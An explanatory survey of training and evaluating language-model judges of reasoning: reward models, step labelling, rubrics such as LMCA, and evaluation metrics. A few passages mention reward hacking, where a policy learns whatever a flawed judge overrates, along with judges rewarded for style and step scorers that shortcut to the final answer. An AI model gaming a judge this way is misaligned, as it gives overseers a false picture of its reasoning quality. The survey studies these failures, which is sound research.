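# Training language models to judge the quality of reasoning

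## What a reasoning judge is and what it is for

A reasoning judge is a language model that reads a piece of reasoning and returns a score, a verdict or a preference. The reasoning may be the working for a calculation, the steps behind a computer program or an argument in moral philosophy, written by a person or another model. Developers mostly use judges on the output of other models, to pick the best of several answers, steer a model while it reasons, supply rewards in training, and grade models. Any capable language model can judge reasoning to some extent when asked, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Training a judge means adjusting a model until its scores agree with trusted labels.

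### How a language model produces a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities:

*p*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / γ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / γ)

The temperature γ controls how random the output is. At temperature 1, three tokens with the numbers 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it.

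A language model's next-token probabilities can be used to score a solution without generating any text. One method is to show the model a problem and a solution, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability of "Yes" as the score. A finer scale works the same way. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a project on philosophical argument, asks for a single digit from 0 to 9 and averages the digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model puts 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8, the score is 7.1.

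Fine-tuning is what makes such a number worth reading. A model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text; fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for one task. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Training shifts the model's parameters so as to lower the average loss. For a judge with score *r* between 0 and 1, and a label *y* that is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss is

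−[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)]

so a judge that gives 0.95 to a bad solution pays about 3.0, and one that gives 0.95 to a good solution pays 0.05. Confident mistakes dominate.

The judge reads a reasoning trace, which is the written steps leading to an answer or conclusion. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) counts the final answer as the last step, and most later work does the same. The split into steps is usually crude, often just a cut at every blank line. A model's written steps may not reflect the computation that produced its answer, so a judge can assess only the text, no matter how it is trained.

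### The forms a judge can take

A pointwise judge scores one trace alone. A typical prompt, like the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), calls for a short analysis followed by a whole number from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge compares two traces and picks the better one. Pairwise judging suits collecting preferences, while *RealMath-Eval* (2026) recommends pointwise scores where the score itself must be meaningful, as in marking a student's work with partial credit. Pairwise judging also takes more computation. Scoring eight traces takes eight pointwise judgments, but comparing each with every other takes 28. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training a model against a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training it against a pointwise one.

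A judge may score the whole trace or a single step. A step scorer takes the problem, the steps so far and one candidate next step, and returns a score for that step. Developers commonly score a full trace by multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest. These methods can give very different results. If ten steps each score 0.95, no single step looks doubtful, but multiplying gives the trace 0.60, while taking the lowest gives it 0.95.

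The remaining choice is whether the judge returns a score immediately (a direct scorer) or writes out its checks before giving a verdict (a generative judge). Writing out the checks takes more computation but leaves a record that a person can read. The field began in 2021 with direct scorers, classifiers that labelled whole solutions to school mathematics problems as right or wrong. From 2024 onwards, with work such as *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), it moved towards judges that reason before they score. Papers call most of these judges "reward models" or "verifiers". An "outcome reward model" judges the whole trace, while a "process reward model" scores individual steps.

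### What a score can mean

A judge's score of 0.9 might mean that the final answer is probably right, that every step is probably valid, or that the argument is a good one on a question with no answer key. People easily confuse these meanings, but the first two can differ even in simple arithmetic, where an invalid step can still lead to the right answer.

Six boxes hold eight pencils each, and five of the pencils are broken. How many are usable? The correct working is 48 − 5 = 43. Now take this trace:

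1. Six boxes of eight pencils make 46 pencils.
2. Three of them are broken.
3. 46 − 3 = 43, so 43 pencils are usable.

The result of step 1 in this trace is two too low. Step 2 is based on a misreading of the problem and takes away two too few. These mistakes cancel, so the final answer is right. Outcome scoring, which compares only the final answer with the key, gives the trace full marks. Process scoring, which checks whether each step is valid, fails it at step 1. Step 3 is harder to label because it subtracts correctly but from wrong figures. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, while others discard the later steps.

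Whether a step is correct is a different question from how likely the trace is to reach the right answer from there. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) stress this difference in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, because a popular way of labelling steps without human help measures the likelihood but treats it as correctness. The method has a model finish the solution several times from a given step. In their own version, a step was marked correct if at least one of eight attempts reached the right answer. By that rule, the false "46 pencils" passes whenever one continuation makes a second error that cancels the first.

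Flawed reasoning can reach the right answer even when its errors don't cancel out. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted a small model's solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning into six types. One is numerical coincidence, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is the correct value. Another is an error that doesn't affect the answer, such as finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the problem asks only for |*x*|. The "miracle step" of the title is a jump to the correct result after working that does not lead there, probably in part because the model had memorised the answer.

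Published estimates of how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning vary widely. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 26% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, as judged by Anthropic's Claude. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found the mismatch extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and argued that flawed reasoning seldom leads to the right answer when so many wrong answers are possible. Difficulty explains some of the variation. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had people check correct answers by hand, the share with flawed reasoning rose as the problems got harder. Differences in what counts as a flaw probably explain a good deal more.

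*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful count for strong recent models, using 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a reasoning error. In eight of those, the model had corrected the error or made it in a line of reasoning it later abandoned. In seven the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was too small to change the answer. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for their conclusion. So these models fairly often make an error somewhere in the working of a right answer, but they rarely reach a right answer by luck. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports something similar for the long traces of two earlier reasoning models, where more than 80% of the faulty steps did not feed into any conclusion.

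That bears on an old dispute over whether to train with outcome labels or process labels. Uesato and colleagues ran the first full comparison, on grade-school word problems. Models that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of answers wrong, compared with 22.3% for models that imitated human working. The reasoning differed much more. Among right answers, 12.4% had a bad step in the best model trained by trial and error on answers alone, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method, though the human ratings behind those figures were noisy. Surprisingly, judges trained only on whether the final answer was right produced step scores that agreed better with the human step labels than with the answer labels they had learned from.

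*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares all four combinations of outcome or process judges and direct or generative judges, trained under one protocol. In mathematics, step scoring still won among direct scorers. Across 14 subject areas, including law and medicine, it lost its advantage, and the most reliable judge was a generative one that assessed the whole trace. These results qualify the view, common for some years, that step labels are better. Lee and colleagues attribute the change to noisy step labels and to a rule that stops at the first mistake, which penalizes a long trace for an error that the model later corrects. This explanation is persuasive because many of the errors in the physics solutions were later corrected in this way.

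Neither approach helps when no step can be proved valid and no answer can be looked up. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if it has no accessible true answer and no accepted method for settling it, but argument can still make progress on it. They bet that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. For example, nobody can say for certain whether utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare, is the right moral theory. Even so, a rater can tell that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is nearly irrelevant to someone who has restricted the theory to finite cases.

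Expert raters sometimes agree closely on how good a critique is. One text in the dataset is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports a belief, and three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique, which correctly locates the hidden "ought" in the second premise, received 0.95, 1 and 1. Most cases are less clear. Anthropic, which has built benchmarks for this kind of reasoning, thinks models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof, and many questions about the risks of advanced AI are of this kind.

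### Four uses

The simplest use of a reasoning judge is to choose among several answers to the same problem. In best-of-*N*, a model writes *N* reasoning traces and the system returns the one the judge scores highest. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no judge and returns the final answer that the most traces reach. Weighted voting combines the two methods by adding up the judge's scores for the traces that reach each answer and returning the answer with the largest total.

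Suppose five traces for the pencil problem end in 41, 41, 41, 43 and 43, and the judge scores them 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. Majority voting returns 41. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and also returns 41, by 1.4 to 1.2. Best-of-N returns 43, the correct answer, because it picks the trace with the highest score. But it relies on that score alone, so it fails if the judge overrates a single bad trace and ranks it first.

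Majority voting is hard to beat as a way to choose among a model's answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues drew eight answers per question from a small mathematics model across seven benchmarks. Majority voting got 66.2% right, and a perfect selector would have got 74.7%. Every step scorer they took from other teams did worse than voting, while their own two reached 67.6% and 69.3%. But voting works by matching short final answers, so it can't choose between proofs or essays, and a judge is the only selector available for those.

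Steering uses the judge earlier, while the model is still writing the solution. At each point the model proposes several possible next steps, a step scorer rates them, and the system continues from a good one. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, argue for this because voting and best-of-N act only on finished solutions, when every candidate may already have gone wrong.

In training, the judge's score becomes a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe: fine-tune a model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human preferences, then have the first model, now called the policy, generate answers and adjust it towards the ones that score well. Developers can do without a judge when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and code, though the pencil trace would then earn full reward. If the answer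 can't be checked, the judge has to supply the reward, and the policy will learn to produce whatever the judge mistakenly scores highly.

Judges also evaluate models. In benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a strong model compares answers in pairs, and the resulting rankings closely match those from human votes. *TRACE* (2026) cites evidence that a model can nonetheless win such comparisons on style without reasoning well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that if a judge supplied the training reward, a final test by the same family of judges is circular, because the policy has already been trained to score well with that judge.

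## Writing the rubric and collecting the labels

A judge learns what "good reasoning" means from examples that a person or a program has already scored, and a rubric is the written rules for scoring them. The rubric matters most where no answer key exists, because it and the people who apply it are then the only standard for the judge's training. Developers can also take labels from final answers, proof checkers or other models, which saves most of the human effort, but each of these sources can teach the judge something other than good reasoning.

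### A rubric for philosophical argument

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset of rated arguments from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Each entry pairs a position, which may be a short argument or a whole blog post, with a critique meant to refute it. Experts score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The argument about Aunt Dahlia comes from this dataset, and the table gives three raters' scores on all seven dimensions for the two critiques of it described earlier. Critique A is wrong that the first premise contains an "ought", and critique B is right that the second does.

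| Dimension | What the rater asks | Critique A | Critique B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the attacked claims were false? | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down its meaning? | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
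| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing? | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | Does it keep to one point? | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Both critiques are clear and concise, and both attack a claim the argument needs. They differ only in strength and correctness, so a judge that rewarded relevance and clear, concise prose would rate them the same. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 made roughly this mistake, giving critique A 0.9 for strength, 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 overall. Cooper and colleagues count this rating among its largest errors on the dataset.

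A critique's centrality is the proportion by which disproving the claims it attacks would refute the position. Its strength is the proportion by which it cuts a reader's confidence in those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. Disproving X would cut that to 50%, a third less, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. A critique that halves confidence in X has a strength of 0.5, so it refutes about a sixth of the position.

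Multiplying centrality by strength also removes an ambiguity about which claim a critique targets. Suppose a critique says that approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, violates an essential criterion, when the criterion isn't really essential. The critique is central but weak if its target is the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, and strong but peripheral if its target is only the claim that approval voting meets this one. Raters do split this way. For one critique of approval voting, Emery Cooper gave a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while Lukas Finnveden gave 0.34 and 0.94. Their products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare models with experts on the product alone, but they kept both dimensions in the rubric because scoring them separately helped raters understand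 one another.

Raters start with the product and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall score. A perfect refutation buried in rambling, mistaken text might get only 0.5. Much of the rubric closes loopholes. Appeals to authority add no strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores 0. The same goes for what raters call "priced in" points, which anyone holding the position would already accept, such as the remark that a policy could have other, unnamed downsides. Adding bad arguments to a good one lowers correctness but usually doesn't change the product. When a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading under which the critique does worst.

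### Who rated, and how far they agreed

The September 2025 version of LMCA, which the paper describes, has 951 critiques of 442 positions and 1,458 ratings. Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, and four others rated between 25 and 130 each. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August 2026 release has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of those arguments. Most entries in both versions have a single rating, so a judge trained on LMCA largely learns to predict one careful person's ratings.

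Expert labels are slow to collect. Rating a short position and critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate, the 1,458 ratings in the earlier version would take between 120 and 365 hours, not counting time for discussion.

When two experts rate a critique very differently, they discuss it. Either may then add a new rating with a reason, and the original stays on record. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest model judges. This catches mistakes, but it could also bias the labels towards the opinions of the models that the dataset is meant to test. In a trial, she felt that seeing the models' judgments helped little beyond the benefit of checking twice.

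That trial was part of a larger test of agreement on the earlier version. Four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two more scored some of them. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings, where they were told to change a score only for reasons about the argument itself. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Most had come from different readings of a text or different ideas of how much detail a refutation needs.

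Three disagreements stayed large. One was about a critique of the position that poverty doesn't reduce freedom because only active interference by others can. The critique compared a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how persuasive the rater found the comparison. Rating arguments instead of conclusions reduces subjectivity, but raters' own intuitions still affect their scores. This noise limits how high any judge can score on the dataset. The estimated limit for the 2026 release is 85 out of 100.

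Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the earlier version. The team generated many such critiques, had its best model judges rate them, and picked out those the judges disagreed on. It added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and chose the final set by hand for variety and interest. This selection directs expert time to critiques that current judges find hard.

But it also creates a shortcut. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Raters didn't see the source, though they could often guess it. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could do well on the dataset just by detecting such differences. Relatively few positions have a good spread of strong and weak critiques, which makes it harder to correct the problem by comparing critiques of the same position.

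### What separate dimensions add

A rubric with several dimensions may measure fewer qualities than it lists. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, use four:

- faithfulness, meaning internal consistency without hidden leaps
- coherence, meaning that each step follows smoothly from the last
- utility, meaning that each step helps and the calculations are right
- factuality, meaning that claims are true and fit the problem

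GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality from 1 to 5, and the average becomes the reasoning score. Across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, the first three correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, while factuality correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the nine models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as the full rubric, with a correlation of 0.994.

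Three of the four questions measure nearly the same quality, so two of them are close to redundant for comparing models, and a plain average gives that quality three quarters of the weight. But these correlations are between averages over many traces. A weak model tends to be both incoherent and bad at arithmetic, so it averages low on both even if the two faults occur in different traces. A judge rating a single trace may still need both questions.

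Factuality does add information beyond the other three dimensions. Some traces from Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning scored 5 on factuality and 2 on the others, because the model solved the problem and then repeated itself at length. The opposite also happens on science questions, where a coherent argument can rest on an invented fact. LMCA has a similar split, since a critique can be entirely true but irrelevant. Separate dimensions help most while people are collecting labels, because they show where two raters disagree and why a score is low. They are less useful as independent evidence of quality.

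Labels of this kind are very cheap. Pathak and colleagues spent about $12 on judging 13,500 traces, less than a tenth of a cent each. To check the scores, ten people each rated 50 samples, and 78% of the model's scores were within one point of theirs. That is a lenient test on a five-point scale, since two raters choosing at random would be that close 52% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 is better evidence. But no two people rated the same sample, so the study can't show how well people agree with each other. The model also sees the correct answer while scoring, which may lead it to reward a trace for reaching that answer. Over all traces, its scores correlated at only 0.15 with those of a step scorer, so two instruments meant to measure reasoning quality can measure quite different things.

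### Paying people to label steps

In mathematics, a rater can usually determine whether a step is right, so the rubric can be much shorter. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected the best-known set of human step labels, PRM800K, at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Labelers marked each step of a model's solution as positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and easy to verify but made no progress, and negative otherwise. To qualify, labelers had to match the researchers' marks on at least 75% of a 30-question test. The researchers continued to test them with hidden questions throughout the work.

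Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After they dropped quality-control items and steps that labelers couldn't complete, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. Because human labels were so expensive, they used a large step scorer instead of people to provide the labels for their detailed comparisons.

Labelers mostly saw "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current step scorer rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. This was meant to get more from each label, since each such solution should contain a mistake the scorer had missed. Labelers stopped at the first step they marked negative. In a simulation with the large step scorer as labeler, choosing solutions in a similar way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

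In the resulting dataset, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. Because of this imbalance, a judge of whole solutions trained on this set could learn to expect failure, and Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on other data. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. Seeing the answer helped them catch their own misunderstandings, but it may also have tempted them to search harder for faults when they knew a solution's answer was wrong.

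### Estimating step labels from final answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, dispensed with human labelers by testing whether a second model, the completer, can reach the correct answer from a given step. If *c* of its *N* attempts succeed, the step gets one of two labels:

hard label = 1 if *c* ≥ 1, otherwise 0

soft label = *c* / *N*

If three of eight attempts succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. The only human input these labels need is the answer key. Wang and colleagues used eight attempts per step and a small mathematics model as the completer. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 to MATH, a set of competition problems.

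Labeling steps by sampling completions replaces human work with computation. *Athena* (2025) notes that the number of completions is the number of steps times the number of attempts per step, so a ten-step solution with eight attempts per step needs 80. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this with a binary search for the first error. The model first generates completions from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A 16-step solution then takes about four rounds of completions instead of 16.

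Many of the resulting labels are wrong. In *SPARE* (2025), completion-based labels matched manual ones for 85 to 87% of steps on GSM8K but only 76% on MATH. A method that compares each step with a reference solution did about as well with 2.3 times fewer tokens. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) reports that human checkers corrected 46 of 450 labels in a software-testing task. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most of the noise to the completer's limits. A weak completer may fail even when the step is sound, and a strong one may reach the right answer despite a bad step. *Athena* therefore keeps only the steps on which a weak and a strong completer agree.

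Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how these labels affect a judge. They trained step scorers on four sets of labels and tested them on ProcessBench and on best-of-eight selection. In ProcessBench, a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

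| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A large model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Completions (Qwen's own) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Completions (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Human labels were far better for finding errors, despite being the smallest dataset. Qwen's own completion labels did slightly better in best-of-eight, which counts only final answers. This fits with completion labels measuring the chance of reaching the right answer. Qwen's completion labels scored higher than human labels on grade-school problems (74.0 to 68.2) but lower on olympiad-level problems (19.8 to 44.3).

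A step scorer can take a shortcut by checking the answer and ignoring the steps. Some ProcessBench solutions reach the right answer through a wrong step, and the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K. Four published step scorers also behave much like judges of the final answer. In more than 40% of solutions, they gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer.

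Zhang and colleagues also asked a large model to judge the steps, and kept a solution only when both methods located the error at the same step. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the large model's labels. On the filtered data, hard labels clearly beat soft ones, which mark down a valid step just because the rest of the problem is difficult.

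### Step labels from models and proof checkers

A model can also label steps directly. This avoids generating many completions, but high overall agreement with people can hide poor agreement on reasoning steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a step scorer for models that search through documents while answering questions. The researchers agreed with 84% of the labels that QwQ-32B, an open Qwen reasoning model, gave to steps in 50 traces. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 for answer steps, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the last figure is rough, but it is still a poor sign for training a judge of reasoning this way.

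Labels based on formal proof can be wrong when a sound step is translated badly. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and uses the result of the check to label the step. In one example, the step correctly uses the fact that *x* − *y* divides *x*ᵐ − *y*ᵐ, but the Lean line writes the name of a library result in a form that the installed version doesn't accept. The pipeline records a "theorem misapplication", which trains the judge to reject a valid step.

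Even a mechanical check needs a rubric. *LeanPRM* labels the first unjustified step as the error, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. A true but unproved step can therefore be an error in *LeanPRM* but acceptable in ProcessBench. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its judge's shortfall on ProcessBench, but doesn't test the idea directly.

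### Damaging good reasoning on purpose

Instead of looking for errors, developers can plant them. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, built a dataset called TraceLift-Groups from 3,000 GSM8K problems and 3,000 programming problems. They started from a reference trace for each problem and had a model make small changes that introduced a chosen type of error. There are seven types in each domain. In mathematics they are:

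- arithmetic slips
- wrong operations
- dropped cases
- mismatched units
- unsupported jumps
- stopping at an intermediate value
- padding with no content

The code errors include poorly chosen algorithms, missing edge cases, off-by-one mistakes and plans too slow for the input size. A model then scores every trace against a rubric with five dimensions. The result is 6,000 groups, each with one good trace and several damaged ones for the same problem, so ranked pairs are easy to form.

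Planting errors in reference traces takes very little human labour. The mathematics half kept 2,989 of its 3,000 groups and has 18,764 damaged traces, about six for each reference. The planted errors also affect some of the rubric's dimensions much more than others. Only 11.5% of the mathematics traces scored low on understanding the problem, while 83.6% scored low on supporting the answer. So the benefit of scoring dimensions separately depends partly on which traces people collect.

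A judge trained on the mathematics groups ranked the reference above the damaged trace in 99.15% of 1,887 held-out pairs. This is weak evidence of how well it detects ordinary reasoning errors, because the held-out traces contain the same seven types of damage, made in the same way. The instructions for damaging mathematics traces also require the new version to imply a wrong final answer, so a judge could succeed by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. By design, the mathematics half has no examples of bad reasoning that reaches a right answer, which is a serious gap because the project's goal was to catch such reasoning.

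Style could also reveal which traces are damaged, because a model edits those and may leave its habits of wording in them, while fixed rules clean up the reference traces. The model is told to keep most of the original text, which limits this risk. Length is a smaller problem. Padded traces average 235 words, compared with 50 for the references and about 51 for the other damaged traces. Han and colleagues point out that this penalises a judge that favours long answers. It also rewards a judge that marks down long answers regardless of quality.

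Even so, a small model seems to learn distinctions from the damaged examples that it doesn't draw from the rubric alone. When Han and colleagues gave the same rubric to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without training it as a judge, it awarded 573 of 600 traces a perfect score.

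## Choosing the test before training

Developers should choose a test before they train a judge, because different measures can rank the same judges differently. A team that picks its measure after seeing the results can usually find one on which its judge looks good. The team also has to set the test material aside before training. With LMCA, that means holding back whole positions, because if one critique of a position is in the training set and another is in the test set, the judge has already learned something about that position's weak points by the time it is tested.

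### What the common measures miss

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the better trace, and random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends heavily on how hard the pairs are. The judge trained on TraceLift-Groups got a near-perfect score on planted errors, but such a score is a poor predictor of accuracy on pairs in which both traces look plausible.

A judge with high pairwise accuracy can still be less reliable at picking the right answer from a larger set. Suppose a judge prefers a right answer to a wrong one 90% of the time and has to find the only right answer among eight. If its seven comparisons between the right answer and the wrong ones were independent, it would succeed 0.9⁷ of the time, or 48%. The true figure would usually be higher, because all seven comparisons involve the same right answer, but still well short of 90%.

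Some judges favour whichever trace comes first in the prompt. To measure position-consistent accuracy, developers present each pair twice, swapping the order, and count it as correct only if the judge is right both times. A judge that always picks the first trace gets 50% on plain accuracy and 0% on position-consistent accuracy. Random guessing gets 25% on the position-consistent measure. This measure matters only for pairwise judges, because judges that score each trace alone aren't given the traces in any order.

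When a judge labels single answers as right or wrong, its overall accuracy can hide extreme leniency. Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBOARD*, had open models judge answers to problems from MATH and other sets, with about as many right answers as wrong ones. On algebra, Mistral 7B was correct 52.1% of the time but caught only 3.2% of the wrong answers, so it must have accepted nearly every answer. Even the best judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with an overall accuracy of 77.9%, missed 43% of the wrong answers.

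Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of empty agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement between the judge and the labels, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often "right" occurs in each. On the algebra results, kappa is about 0.02 for Mistral 7B and 0.55 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Correcting for chance matters even more when one label is much more common than the other. If 90% of steps are correct, a judge that approves every step agrees with 90% of the labels but has a kappa of 0. A weighted version of kappa, used for scores on a scale, penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa changes with the mix of right and wrong answers in the test, so values from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

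Bi and colleagues also give the judges Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A judge beats a rival when its verdict matches the label and the rival's does not. The rating ranks a judge against the others in the test but doesn't measure how reliable it is, and a more accurate judge can have a lower rating. On algebra, Qwen3-8B was right more often than Mistral 7B (57.4% to 52.1%) but had a slightly lower rating (976 to 978).

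For graded scores, the usual measure is Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the judge's scores follow the experts' scores along a straight line. It ignores whether the two sets of scores have the same average or spread. If experts give three critiques 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and the judge gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the correlation is 1. This judge could be used to pick the best critique, but its scores are too high to use for deciding which critiques are good enough to publish.

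A judge is calibrated if its scores match how often solutions are right, so that about 90% of the solutions it scores at 0.9 are right. Calibration matters whenever a developer sets a cut-off or adds up scores, as in weighted voting. It isn't enough by itself, because a judge that scores every solution at the overall fraction that are right is calibrated but can't tell right solutions from wrong ones.

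Mean squared error, a common measure for graded scores, mixes calibration with the ability to tell good from bad. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a judge that is right 80% of the time about critiques that experts rated either 0 or 1. Its squared error is 0.20 if it answers with 0 and 1, but falls to 0.16 if it keeps the same verdicts and answers with 0.17 and 0.83. On LMCA, only a few frontier models had a lower squared error than a constant guess of the average rating, which is a little over 0.3. Many of the others could rank critiques much better than chance, but squared error alone would have made them look useless.

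Step scorers are often tested on whether they can find the first wrong step in a solution. ProcessBench uses an F1 score, which is low if a judge does badly on either correct or flawed solutions. A judge that accepts 90% of the correct solutions and finds the error in 50% of the flawed ones scores 64, below the simple average of 70, and one that never reports an error scores 0. This measure ignores everything after the first error, including any later correction. It also gives full credit to a judge that picks the right step for the wrong reason.

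The gain in best-of-N is closer to actual use. It compares the answers the judge selects with those from majority voting and from a perfect selector. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the best step scorer captured about 36% of the possible gain over voting. The result depends on which model wrote the answers and how many it wrote. The test also requires an answer key, and it gives full credit for a right answer with bad reasoning.

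### The ranking error

To compare a judge with LMCA's expert raters, the September 2025 paper uses the weighted pairwise ranking error rate, or ranking error for short, which covers only pairs of critiques of the same position. If the judge puts a pair in the same order as the expert, the loss is 0. If the judge reverses the pair, the loss is the difference between the expert's two scores. If the judge gives both critiques the same score, the loss is half that difference. The ranking error is the average of these losses over the pairs for each position, then over positions.

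Suppose experts rate three critiques of one position at 1.0, 0.35 and 0.05, and the judge gives them 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Pair | Experts | Judge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1.0 and 0.35 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.65 |
| P and R | 1.0 and 0.05 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0 |
| Q and R | 0.35 and 0.05 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 |

The judge reverses one pair, so the ranking error is 0.65/3, or about 0.22. Without the weighting it would be 1/3. The weighting makes sense because a reversal matters less when experts see little difference between two critiques, and a very small difference may be noise. If the experts had rated P and Q at 0.45 and 0.43, reversing them would have added only 0.02 to the numerator.

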